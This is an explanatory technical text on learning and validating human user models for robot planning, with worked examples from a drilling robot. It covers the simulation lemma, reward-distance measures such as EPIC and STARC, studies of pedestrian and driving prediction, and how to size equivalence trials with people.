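A language model can also serve as the user model, as Zhang and Soh proposed in *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (2023). "Zero-shot" means that the language model gets no training on the task. They wanted to avoid both the strong assumptions of handcrafted models and the effort of collecting interaction data. They first tested language models on benchmark datasets, then used them for planning in two situations that involved a person's trust in a robot.

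For the drilling robot, a developer could describe the workbench and a safe or efficient person to a language model, ask how likely that person is to step back, and use the answer in the belief update. This would replace the numbers 0.8 and 0.2 without any recordings. But the language model could describe both types plausibly and still get the probabilities wrong.

Language models are likely to understate how much people's behavior varies. *Sim4IA-Bench* (2025), which concerns simulated users of search engines and chatbots, cites studies in which language models behaved unrealistically or varied less than people do. Suppose a language model estimates that efficient people step back 99% of the time and safe people 1%, when the true figures are 80% and 20%. After seeing one step back, the robot would calculate a 99% probability that the person is efficient, when it should be 80%.

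Suppose waiting for a second sign carries a penalty of 0.1. Using the language model's figures, the robot calculates that drilling at once is worth 4 × 0.99 − 3 = 0.96 and waiting is worth 0.98 − 0.1 = 0.88, so it drills. With the true figures, drilling is worth 0.2 and waiting is worth 0.52 − 0.1 = 0.42, so it should have waited. When a user model overstates how predictable people are, the robot has too little reason to check what they want.

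Matching the average behaviour of a group is not enough either. Suppose half of the workers are efficient, half are safe, and the group steps back 50% of the time. A language model that predicted 50% for every worker would match this average, but the robot could not learn a worker's type by watching them, because stepping back would be equally likely for both types.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) examines how researchers have checked simulations against data from people. Several of its examples compare averages, such as the average offers of simulated players and real communities in bargaining games, or the average amount that simulated and real consumers are willing to pay. Comparing averages can be enough for a study of markets, but a robot has to predict what the individual in front of it will do.

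*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) tested whether an experiment with simulated participants would lead to the same findings as one with real people. Gröner and Chiou studied algorithms that learn a person's preferred writing style over repeated interactions, using 30 people and GPT-4o as participants. They found signs of bias and a lack of depth in GPT-4o's writing and judgements, which kept it from simulating people accurately. The people's answers also showed signs of bias, so GPT-4o was not always wrong when its answers differed from theirs. Gröner and Chiou present the study as a case analysis of these difficulties rather than a verdict on simulated participants in general, and it tested only one language model, now two years old.

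Neither that study nor the work on search engines and chatbots involved a robot. *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (2026) is closer to the topic because it examines whether robots can judge their own encounters with people. Its subtitle, "Engagement Validity and the Strangeness Failure", suggests that such ratings can capture how engaged a person is but not how strange they find the robot. The drilling robot needs the probability that this particular worker will step back before the encounter begins, and even an accurate rating afterwards would not provide it.

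## Does a more accurate user model make the robot plan better?

A more accurate user model does not always make the robot plan better. An error in the model matters only if it changes what the robot does, and the usual measures of accuracy don't account for this. Suppose the drilling robot has seen a person step back from the bench, so the correct belief that the person is efficient is 0.8. Model A has slightly wrong probabilities and gives 0.9. Model B gives 0.7.

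The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a model's probabilities q are from the true probabilities p:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_i p_i · ln(p_i / q_i)

For the two models, in units called nats, this gives

A: 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) = −0.0942 + 0.1386 = 0.044

B: 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) = 0.1068 − 0.0811 = 0.026

Model B is closer to the truth than model A but leads to a worse decision. Drilling is worthwhile when the belief is above 0.75, so the robot drills with model A and earns 0.2 on average, while with model B it waits and earns nothing. The estimated value of drilling is off by 0.4 in both models (0.6 with A and −0.2 with B), but only B's error changes the sign. A model with a belief of 0.99 would be about 17 times as far from the truth as B, and the robot would still drill.

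A different decision can reverse the ranking. If the robot can also wait for a second sign at a penalty of 0.1, as in the language-model example, the two models compare as follows:

| Expected reward | True belief (0.8) | Model A (0.9) | Model B (0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drill at once | 0.20 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| Wait for a second sign | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.28 |

With model A the robot now drills too soon and loses 0.22, while with model B it correctly waits for the sign. So an engineer can't tell which model is better for planning without knowing what the robot has to decide. Greater accuracy also didn't guarantee more reward in the merge task, where wrong predictions helped a short-sighted planner, or in the kitchen simulation, where a hybrid got more reward than a model copied from the simulated person.

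### How much a small error can cost

The *simulation lemma* bounds how much reward a robot can lose through errors in its model. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives the classic bound and a tighter one. Both apply to MDPs, and a MOMDP can be treated as an MDP by including the belief in the state.

Every reward lies between 0 and 1, γ is the discount factor, and ε_R is the largest error in any reward. The largest total error in the probabilities of what happens next is ε_T, where the total is the sum of the absolute differences over all possible outcomes. If a model assigns a probability of 0.80 to someone stepping back and the true probability is 0.75, its probability for stepping back is 0.05 too high and its probability for staying is 0.05 too low, so the total error is 0.1.

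The value of a situation under a given policy is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. In reality this is V = R + γPV, where P contains the probabilities of the next situation, and in the model it is V̂ = R̂ + γP̂V̂. Subtracting one from the other gives

V − V̂ = (R − R̂) + γ(P − P̂)V + γP̂(V − V̂)

Let D be the largest gap between V and V̂. The first term is at most ε_R, and the last is at most γD because P̂ only averages the gaps. In the middle term, the model has moved up to ε_T/2 of the probability to the wrong situations, and the values of two situations can differ by at most 1/(1 − γ). Therefore

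D ≤ ε_R + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)) + γD

D ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

With a discount of 0.9, the highest possible value is 10. If the rewards are correct and the total transition error is 0.1 per step, the formula gives an upper bound of 4.5 on the error in the model's estimate of a policy's value.

The *planning loss* is the reward that the robot loses by planning with the model instead of the truth. It can be twice the model's error in valuing a single policy, because the model may undervalue the best policy by 4.5 and overvalue another by 4.5, and the robot will choose the one with the higher estimated value. The classic lemma thus allows a loss of 9 out of 10.

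Lobel and Parr point out that this derivation overcounts. It adds another 5% of misplaced probability at each step, which would come to more than the whole after 20 steps. They instead track the probability that the model still has in the right place, which is at least 0.95ᵗ after t steps, and obtain

D ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

In the example this is 10 − 1/0.145 = 3.1, so the planning loss is at most about 6.2.

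No general formula can improve on the 3.1, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches it. In a user-model version of that case, a contented worker never leaves and the robot earns 1 at every step, but the model gives the worker a 5% chance of leaving for good at each step. The true value is 10, and the value under the model is 6.9. This error is harmless if the robot has no other plan to choose. If it has one that reliably earns 0.7 per step, worth 7 in total, it will choose that plan and earn 3 less than it could have.

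Even the improved guarantee is almost uninformative for a realistic model. To guarantee a loss of no more than 1 out of 10, the total error would have to stay below about 0.012, which means misplacing only 0.6% of the probability. Estimating a probability near 0.8 with a standard error of 0.6 percentage points takes about 4,400 observations of the same situation, and the drilling study had 54 demonstrations.

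The lemma assumes that the model's error could be at its worst in every situation. A version in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) has a looser constant but averages the error over the situations that a policy leads to in the model. Errors in situations that the policy never reaches don't affect this bound, so an engineer who can collect only limited data should collect it in situations that the robot's plans are likely to reach.

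### Training a model for decisions

In model-based reinforcement learning, a program learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to choose actions. Engineers usually train the model to make the recorded data as probable as possible, then use it to maximise a reward that was not part of the training. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) named this problem *objective mismatch*. In a later survey, *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Wei, Lambert and colleagues report that a model's predictive accuracy often does not correlate with the quality of the resulting actions.

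A strong planner can make the mismatch worse. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, note that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail at one crucial step that a program learns to reach repeatedly. Suppose a model is right about a worker in 99 situations out of 100, but in the other it wrongly predicts that the worker will hold up a heavy panel if the robot lets go. Letting go would free the robot to start its next job, so the planner will steer towards the situation where the model is wrong.

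Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed judging models by the values they produce. For a policy π and a function v that assigns a value to each situation, planning programs repeatedly calculate

(T_π v)(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ · v(s′) ]

where r is the reward for action a in situation s, and s′ is the next situation. Two models are *value equivalent* if this calculation gives the same result in both, for every policy and every function in chosen sets. Suppose 90% of workers who step back go to the left, but the model says 50%. This adds a divergence of 0.37 nats, far more than the error of model A or B. If both sides are clear of the drill, it changes no values and the robot can ignore it. Grimm argues that the same principle explains the success of MuZero, a game-playing program that plans with a learned model.

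A model can lead to good decisions without being value equivalent to the truth. Model A values drilling at 0.6 instead of 0.2, yet the robot still chooses correctly in the simple choice between drilling and waiting. Dann and colleagues observe that matching only the value of the best policy would be too weak a requirement. A model that valued waiting at 0.2 and drilling at 0 would have the correct best value, but the robot would wait when it should drill.

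Researchers have also tried to train models for how they will be used. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) trains the model and the policy on a single objective, which also steers the policy away from situations where the model's predictions look unrealistic. Dann and colleagues search for the policy whose value the model predicts least accurately, then correct the model for that policy. In simulated control tasks, this reduced prediction errors by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that mattered.

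These methods are harder to apply to people. To measure a policy's true value, a robot has to follow it with people, even if the policy was chosen because the model is wrong. The methods also need a reward to determine which details are safe to ignore, but in a user model the reward is among the things the robot is unsure about. A model that leaves out details can also fail when the task changes. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) still treats objective mismatch as unsolved, and describes it as often acceptable for a single task but critical to address when the environment changes.

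### Robots among walking people

In *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds* (2023), Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa tested whether predicting people's movements more accurately helps a robot navigate among them. A self-balancing robot crossed a 3.6 by 4.5 metre space where people were walking, and predicted their paths with either the constant-velocity rule or S-GAN, a neural network trained on recordings of pedestrians. One version of S-GAN made a single prediction of everyone's movements and the other made 20. The people cooperated, walked straight ahead without avoiding the robot, or suddenly turned back.

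| Average prediction error, in metres | Cooperative | Aggressive | Distracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-GAN, 20 guesses | 0.257 | 0.276 | 0.345 |
| S-GAN, one guess | 0.357 | 0.393 | 0.504 |
| Constant velocity | 0.389 | 0.334 | 0.462 |

With 20 guesses, S-GAN had the lowest error in every condition, but the robot did not keep significantly further from people or reach its goal significantly sooner. Poddar and colleagues call the robot's performance with S-GAN and with the simple rule indistinguishable. That claim is too strong, because each version had only 10 or 20 trials per condition and they report no equivalence test.

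The difference in accuracy may also be smaller than it looks. In their charts, Poddar and colleagues scored only the best of the network's guesses. If the table does the same, one good guess out of 20 was enough for a low error, while the robot had to plan for all 20. They suggest two other explanations. One is that even the best predictions were often nearly a metre off, which is a lot in such a small space. The other is that S-GAN also predicts the robot's own path, so its predictions about people probably became less reliable whenever the robot took a different path.

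*How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study with 80 people, half in Michigan and half in Toulouse. Pairs of people built towers of blocks at small tables around a 3.5-metre square while a robot travelled between the tables. Each pair worked with five versions of the robot. One ignored people, one assumed they would stand still, and one used the constant-velocity rule. Another used a neural network called HST, and the last used CoHAN, a planner that assumes people and robots share the work of avoiding each other.

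Teams completed fewer goals per second when prediction error was lower (p < 0.001), and prediction error had no significant relation to how uncomfortable people felt. Teams also completed more goals with the robot that ignored people than with HST or CoHAN, although people felt more discomfort with it than with HST. A fast walker covers more ground during the 4.8 seconds of a prediction, which tends to make the error in metres larger, and also finishes more towers, so these results don't show that accurate predictions slow people down.

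An average error in metres also doesn't show the direction of the mistake. Suppose someone walks at 1 metre per second towards a point 3 metres away, and the robot must travel 1 metre to get past that point first. The person arrives after 3 seconds, but the robot needs 3.3 seconds at the study's top speed of 0.3 metres per second. Two models that predict walking speeds of 0.8 and 1.2 metres per second have the same average error. With the first, the person's predicted arrival is after 3.75 seconds, so the robot sets off and blocks the way. With the second, it is after 2.5 seconds, so the robot waits. Stratton and colleagues found that predictions with similar average errors varied widely in their speed errors.

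CoHAN's user model was misspecified. The researchers measured how far each party moved to avoid a collision, and in Michigan people on average moved slightly towards one. CoHAN's average error there was 1.51 metres, compared with 0.95 metres in Toulouse, where people gave way slightly. People may have found the Toulouse robot harder to ignore because it weighed 227 kilograms, compared with 25 for the Michigan robot, but the two groups also differed in other ways.

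### Predictions that change the traffic

As in the merge task, a self-driving car's predictions change how it drives and so how other drivers respond. Tests on fixed recordings can't measure this effect, because the recorded drivers do the same thing whatever the car predicts. In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Tran, Wu and colleagues compared eight prediction methods on recordings from a traffic simulator, then used each one to guide a car in the same simulator. They scored the driving on safety, speed and smoothness, using two planners. One was a simple planner that avoids collisions over a short period, and the other was DESPOT, which plans under uncertainty much as a POMDP planner does.

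Accuracy on the recordings had no significant correlation with driving performance, and with DESPOT, the methods with larger errors tended to drive better. But when the researchers measured accuracy while each method was guiding the car, methods with lower errors tended to drive better. They calculate that measuring accuracy this way removed 77.0% of the disparity between accuracy and driving performance for the simple planner and 70.3% for DESPOT.

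Their figures imply that the correlation between error and performance, ideally −1, went from about 0 to −0.77 for the simple planner and from 0.65 to −0.51 for DESPOT. If each method counts as one data point, a correlation of −0.51 across eight methods is not statistically significant. The percentages also can't be added up as shares of a whole, because allowing for several possible futures accounted for another 70% with the simple planner. These results show that testing in use has an advantage more clearly than they show how large it is.

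The time that a prediction takes also matters. These are some of the driving scores with DESPOT, where higher is better:

| Prediction method | Seconds per prediction | Real time | 10 times as long to plan | 30 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.001 | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 0.001 | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
| LSTM, a basic neural network | 0.010 | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
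| HiVT, a more complex network | 0.024 | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| Most similar past path | 0.224 | 0.526 | 0.648 | 0.692 |

In real time, the constant-velocity rule led to the best driving because it left DESPOT more time to compare plans. When DESPOT had 30 times as long to plan, the basic network led to slightly better driving than the rule. Faster computers would therefore help the networks, but all the other road users in this experiment were simulated.

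### When accuracy does matter

Accuracy matters most when the alternative model is badly wrong about what people do. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested this with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it. They had about 16 usable recordings of pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They used half of these to train a network to imitate a human player, then used reinforcement learning to train a program to cook with this imitation. Other programs trained only with copies of themselves or with other programs, which in effect built in the assumption that people play as the programs do.

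Sixty people each played with one type of program in all five kitchens. The program trained with the human model scored significantly higher than those trained with copies of themselves (p = 0.01) or with a group of programs (p < 0.01). Carroll and colleagues excluded 41 games from this analysis, including many in which people mainly tested or obstructed their partner. With those games included, the advantage over the program trained with copies of itself was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

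The human model was far from perfect, but it predicted people much better than the assumptions about partners built into the other programs did. One program, trained with copies of itself, used only the top pot in a kitchen with two, and waited there while its human partner filled the other. In the two kitchens where the human model was least accurate, the program trained with it did less well. Carroll and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the poor model.

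Practice with a less predictable partner could also have helped, whether or not that partner resembled a person. Carroll and colleagues think this unlikely to be the main reason but don't rule it out. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) gives some support for the benefit of variety. It trained a program to cope with many ways of sharing the work, and in a test with 25 people in one kitchen, the program scored higher than an expert human partner (p = 0.045). *CooT* (2025) still uses the game to study people, but has each participant play with seven programs in each of three kitchens, so differences in skill between participants distort the comparison less.

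A program that searches for the best plan can need a more accurate user model than one that learns by practice. Carroll and colleagues also built a search-based planner and tested it with a second imitation of a human player, trained on the other half of the recordings. The planner did well when it used the exact model of its partner. When it used the first imitation instead, it often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing, even though the two imitations were probably more like each other than like a real person. To keep the search manageable, the researchers had the planner assume that its partner would always take the most probable action.

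An error about what the person wants can be just as damaging. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a version of the game with tomatoes as well as onions. A human player who dislikes onions collects only tomatoes, but a program trained with partners who all played for the highest score still adds onions to the pot. The mixed soup matches no order, so it earns nothing.

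## What tests show that a learned model is good enough for planning?

A team that has learned a user model from recordings can test it in five ways. The easiest needs only the recordings, and the most convincing is a trial in which people work with the robot. The easier tests are worth running first because each can reveal a bad model before anyone has to work with a robot that uses it.

### Predicting people the model has never met

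The first test is to train the model on data from all but one person, check how well it predicts that person, and repeat this for each person, as in the drilling study. Leaving out single video frames is not enough, as the bartender study showed.

The model should predict a person's later actions from their earlier ones, because a robot's belief about the person depends on how those actions are related. Suppose that in one model, efficient people step back from the bench with probability 0.8 and safe people with probability 0.2, while in another the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. If the types are equally common, both models predict that half of all people will step back the first time, so one observation per person can't distinguish the models. But after someone has stepped back once, the first model predicts that they will do it again with probability 0.68, and the second with probability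 0.52.

Small samples give very uncertain estimates of accuracy. In the drilling study, the clustering algorithm matched an expert's labels 96.5% of the time, but the study had only 18 people. Even if the algorithm had matched the expert on 17 of them, its true rate could plausibly be as low as 73%.

A model that passes can predict how new people from the same population will act when they do the same task with a robot that behaves as it did in the recordings, but the robot's plans may still be bad. Huang et al. (2015) give an example from teaching software that uses a model of the student to decide when to move on to the next skill. Two models predicted students' answers equally well, but one implied that a student needed a lot of practice and the other that about three exercises were enough. In another example, the model that predicted better was less plausible. A team can look for this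 problem by fitting its user model to different halves of its participants and checking whether the robot's policy changes.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

To test whether a model has learned what people want the robot to do, the team can compare the learned reward with a *reference reward*, one it has good reason to trust. Checking how well the model predicts people's actions doesn't test this.

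Subtracting one reward from the other is a misleading way to compare them. Rewards of +2 for drilling early with an efficient person and −6 for doing so with a safe one differ by up to 3 points from the original +1 and −3, but lead to the same behaviour. Rewards of +0.01 and −0.03 lead to the opposite behaviour from −0.01 and +0.03, even though the values are very close.

Two rewards can also differ by *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from situation s to s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function that assigns a number to each situation. If Φ counts the drilled holes and there is no discounting, the robot earns an extra point for each hole it drills. Every completed job has three holes, so every policy that finishes the job gains three points and the ranking of these policies stays the same.

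Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, define a distance that ignores scale and shaping, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). The first step removes any shaping from each reward R:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The small letters stand for a particular situation, action and next situation. The capitals stand for random ones, and E is the average over them. The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over a chosen range of transitions, called the *coverage distribution*, and turns it into a distance:

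D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only in scale and shaping, and 1 for exact opposites.

For a robot that makes a single decision, γ is 0, and the first step only subtracts the average reward over the robot's actions in each situation. With the drilling robot's handwritten and learned rewards from earlier sections, this gives:

| | Efficient: drill | Efficient: wait | Safe: drill | Safe: wait |
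|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten reward | 1 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| After the first step | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Learned reward | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| After the first step | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The correlation is 0.89 and the distance is 0.23. If the team compared the rewards for each human type separately, both distances would be 0, because EPIC ignores scale. The team would then miss the difference that lowers the robot's threshold for drilling from 0.75 to 0.5, so it has to compare the rewards across all the human types at once.

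Gleave and colleagues prove that the reward lost by planning with the wrong reward function falls to zero as that function's distance from the true one does. But their upper bound on the loss is the distance multiplied by 16K/(1 − γ) and by the size of the reward, where γ is the discount factor and K depends on how well the coverage distribution matches the situations that the robot's policies lead to. With even coverage of the drilling task's 54 states and two actions, K could be as high as 5,832. At that value and a discount factor of 0.9, 16K/(1 − γ) would exceed 900,000, so the bound guarantees very little even when the distance is small.

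The distance was more useful in a simulated maze. Two learned rewards at distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the true one led to near-expert behaviour, while two at 0.57 and 0.78 led to poor behaviour. Another reward, designed to get a misleadingly low distance, matched the true reward except near one remote spot, where it was higher than at the real goal. Random movements seldom reached that spot, so its distance was only 0.02 when they were used as the coverage distribution. A program trained on this reward did about as badly as one trained on the worst learned reward. Adding an expert's movements to the random ones raised the distance to 0.40.

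A team should therefore include in its tests situations that the robot's new plans might create, as well as those in the recordings. The drawback is that a learned reward's values may be inaccurate outside its training data, where EPIC can evaluate it, as *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, propose a family of distances that also use the probabilities of what happens next (the name is short for Standardised Reward Comparison). One version has three steps:

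1. Replace each reward with c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)], where V is the value of each situation under a fixed policy, such as acting at random.
2. Divide the result by its overall size, which removes the scale.
3. Measure the ordinary distance between the two results.

This distance is 0 only if the two rewards rank every policy in the same order. Skalse and colleagues prove that a small distance is sufficient and necessary for a low worst-case loss. Across 49,152 pairs of random rewards, the distance had a correlation of 0.86 with the reward actually lost, compared with 0.78 for EPIC.

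*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) halves the distance between rewards so that it runs from 0 to 1, and notes that almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart. A score of 0.5 therefore means that the rewards are unrelated, not that the learned one is half right. Estimates from samples can be far too high. In a simulated arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90, on a scale from 0 to 2, between two rewards whose true distance was 0. The estimates still ranked the rewards correctly.

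STARC has a further difficulty with user models, because what happens next depends partly on how people act, which the model may have wrong.

The main obstacle to using either distance is that the learned reward must be compared with the true one, which Gleave and colleagues say is rarely possible outside benchmarks. Researchers can create a true reward by telling participants what to want, as several studies in earlier sections did, but a factory can't do this with its workers' own preferences. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods and trusting those that agree. This helps only if the methods don't share a mistake, such as a missing feature.

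### Scoring every plan under every model

The third test measures how much reward the robot would lose by planning with the wrong model. A team can estimate this loss in simulation, but a simulation based on the same model as the plan will make the plan look too good. *Robust Evaluation Matrix* (Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill, 2017) describes this problem in teaching software, where simulated students could make a new teaching policy look better than it was. It proposes scoring each policy under several student models, including ones that were not used to produce it. Two case studies show how this can identify policies that may fail with actual students and policies that may help them.

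Suppose the drilling robot's handwritten rewards are +1 and −3, and it starts with a belief of 0.5 that the person is efficient. It can drill after seeing the person step back once, or take a penalty of 0.1 to watch a second time and drill only if they step back again. In an expert's model, efficient people step back with probability 0.8 and safe people with probability 0.2. In a learned model fitted to too few people, these probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01.

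With the expert's model, drilling after one sign is worth 0.5 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. Watching for a second sign is worth 0.5 × 0.64 − 3 × 0.5 × 0.04 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.21, so the planner chooses that. The same calculation with the learned model favours drilling after one sign:

| Policy | Scored under the expert's model | Scored under the learned model |
|---|---|---|
| From the expert's model: wait for two signs | 0.21 | 0.44 |
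| From the learned model: drill after one sign | 0.10 | 0.48 |

Only scores in the same column are comparable, because each column assumes a different user model. The learned policy's 0.48 under its own model and the expert policy's 0.21 under its own therefore don't show that the learned policy is more than twice as good. Compared with the expert policy, the learned policy scores 0.04 higher if the learned model is right and 0.11 lower if the expert's model is right. It is the better choice only if the team is at least 73% sure of the learned model.

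A policy that does well in every column does not depend on the choice between these models, but it could still fail with people whom none of them describes. If every model omits the workers who want drilling to start after the second screw, the problem won't show up in the table. Adding models built by different people using different methods makes a shared mistake less likely.

### Simulated people who depart from the data

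A *stress test* changes the simulated people until the robot's plan fails. *Optimizing Representations and Policies for Question Sequencing using Reinforcement Learning* applies this idea to online teaching by testing a policy with simulated learners who are stronger or weaker than those in the data.

For the drilling robot, an engineer could keep efficient people's probability of stepping back at 0.8 and gradually raise the probability for safe people. Drilling after one sign becomes worse than never drilling early once safe people step back more than 27% of the time, while drilling after two signs remains worthwhile up to 42%. If the team's data can't rule out a rate of 30%, drilling after one sign is too risky.

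A useful stress test can simulate people who switch type during the job, want something not on the list, or behave differently once they learn what the robot does. The engineer should also vary the sensors' error rate. Nikolaidis and colleagues describe their drilling policy as robust to departures from the demonstrations, but their simulation changed only the order of the screws. A stress test covers only the departures that somebody thought of, and a model can pass because the engineer chose easy ones.

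A language model could simulate a wider range of people, but recent studies of software assistants suggest that it would often be too easy to work with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and lacked realistic frustration, so the assistants succeeded more often with them than with people. A simulated worker that was too cooperative might always make room for the drill.

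Tests with simulated users can underestimate or overestimate how often an assistant succeeds with people. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), assistants succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks where they had always failed with simulated users. On tasks where they had succeeded with simulated users 60% of the time, they succeeded with people 39.0% of the time. A team therefore can't correct the results by subtracting a fixed amount. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that simulators represent some demographic and dialect groups less faithfully than others.

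Better simulators can help rank assistants. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gave language models profiles of users' backgrounds and writing styles. The simulated users' ratings of assistants had a rank correlation of 0.7 with people's ratings. This is good enough to help choose which versions to test with people, but it doesn't predict how well any version will do.

*Sim4IA-Bench* notes that how to validate a simulator depends on its use. For planning, the simulated workers should match real ones in how often each type steps back and in how they respond when the robot moves. *Proxy-Validated LLM UX Micro-Simulations* (2026) compares simulated responses with public data and uses resampling to show how uncertain the match is. A robotics team could do the same with its recordings, keeping each person's actions together when resampling instead of drawing single actions.

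### A trial with people

Only a trial shows how people respond to the plans the learned model produces. To claim that the learned model is as good as a handcrafted one, the team needs an equivalence test like the one in the box study, with a published margin.

A non-significant difference doesn't support that claim. Suppose 12 people rate both robots on a five-point scale, and the learned one scores 0.4 points lower on average, with a standard deviation of 1 for the paired differences. The p-value is about 0.19, but the 90% confidence interval runs from 0.92 points worse to 0.12 points better.

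Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests* that researchers can conclude equivalence at the usual 5% level if the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. A result can pass this test even if the difference is statistically significant. For example, with 400 people and an average difference of 0.1, the interval would run from about 0.02 to 0.18, which excludes zero but is well within a margin of 0.5.

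The team should fix the margin before the trial, preferably in units with a practical meaning. Suppose an expert needs 40 hours to write a model, and the robot will do 10,000 jobs. If an hour of the worker's time costs the same as an hour of the expert's, using a learned model saves money as long as it adds less than 14.4 seconds to each job, so the team can use that as the margin for completion time. With a margin of 0.5 points for ratings, a robot could pass even if half of the workers rated it one point lower, so the team should ask whether the workers would accept that.

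The number of people needed for a paired comparison is approximately

n = ((z_α + z_β/2) · σ / Δ)²

where Δ is the margin and σ is the standard deviation of the paired differences. For a 5% error rate and 80% power, the two z values are 1.645 and 1.282. (Power is the probability that the test will confirm equivalence when the robots really are equal.) A margin of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 give 34.3, so the team needs about 35 people. To pass, the average difference in the sample must be below about 0.2 points.

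The requirement changes quickly with the assumptions:

| What changes | People needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35 |
| The learned robot is truly 0.1 points worse | 41 |
| The learned robot is truly 0.2 points worse | 69 |
| The standard deviation is 1.5 | 78 |
| The margin is 0.25 | 138 |
| The team only has to show that the learned robot is not worse by 0.5 or more | 25 |

If each person used only one robot, and ratings within each group had a standard deviation of 1, the trial would need about 70 people per group. Having everyone use both robots removes much of the difference between generous and strict raters, which is why *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) measured the same people repeatedly. It planned for 30 participants, enough to detect a medium effect. *Understanding User Preferences of a Slope-Aware Variable-Admittance Filter* (2026),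 a study of a robot guide dog, planned for 15, enough to detect a large effect. These sample sizes suited exploratory studies looking for differences, but neither would be enough for this trial.

Teams should recruit extra people as well. *Meet My Sidekick!* (2026) excluded 9 of 45 participants because of robot failures and survey errors. At that rate, a team would have to recruit 44 people to finish with 35.

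Even a large study can fail to show that methods are equivalent. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) tested methods for helping language models infer what people think, with 50 people in each of two groups. It found no strong or consistent preference for any method and concluded that the differences were probably subtle. That is reasonable, but high power to detect a difference does not establish equivalence, which requires testing whether the differences fall within a preset margin.

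A bad model can pass a trial too. The participants may be students who are more patient than the eventual users, or the task may be so easy that any robot does well. Lakens stresses that a finding of equivalence applies only to the measure and setting tested.

### Which robots the trial should include

Including a robot with no user model shows whether the trial could have detected a bad model. In the drilling task, this robot would wait until all three screws were in place. If people rate it as highly as the others, either the task doesn't need a user model or the ratings are too coarse. The learned model should therefore clearly outperform having no model, as well as being equivalent to the handcrafted one. Manual control, as in the box study, is a useful addition, but it tests something different because the person does the robot's planning.

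Comparing a full model with a simple rule, such as "drill when the person steps back", shows whether the model is worth the extra effort. The constant-velocity rule was hard to outperform in several of the pedestrian and driving studies.

The trial also needs several experts, which the box study lacked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average ratings of different experts' models vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. A trial with one expert could not establish equivalence to experts in general within 0.5 points at 80% power, however many participants it had, because adding participants doesn't reduce the uncertainty about how typical that expert is. With five experts the trial would need about 90 participants, and with ten about 50. Each participant needs to try only one expert's model, as long as the team divides the participants evenly among the models.

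The experts' models can be wrong, so they should be treated as competitors to the learned model rather than as ground truth. A learned model that corrects an expert's wrong user types will score worse on agreement with that expert than one that reproduces them. Where the models disagree, they have to be judged by how well they match what people choose and how well the team works.

### A protocol for a team

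1. List the decisions the robot has to make. Choose one main measure, such as completion time, and fix the equivalence margin.
2. Record each participant several times. Set aside about a third of the people for testing, and give the rest of the recordings to the experts and the algorithm.
3. Have at least five experts write models independently, and log everybody's hours, including time spent choosing features and labelling data. Then freeze all the models.
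4. Test predictions on the people set aside. Reject a learned model that can't beat the simple rule, unless its errors would not affect any of the listed decisions.
5. Compare the rewards across all human types together. Find the situations where they disagree most, and ask the people set aside what they would want the robot to do there.
6. Compute every policy with the same planner and score it under every model. Investigate any policy that does worse than the robot without a user model.
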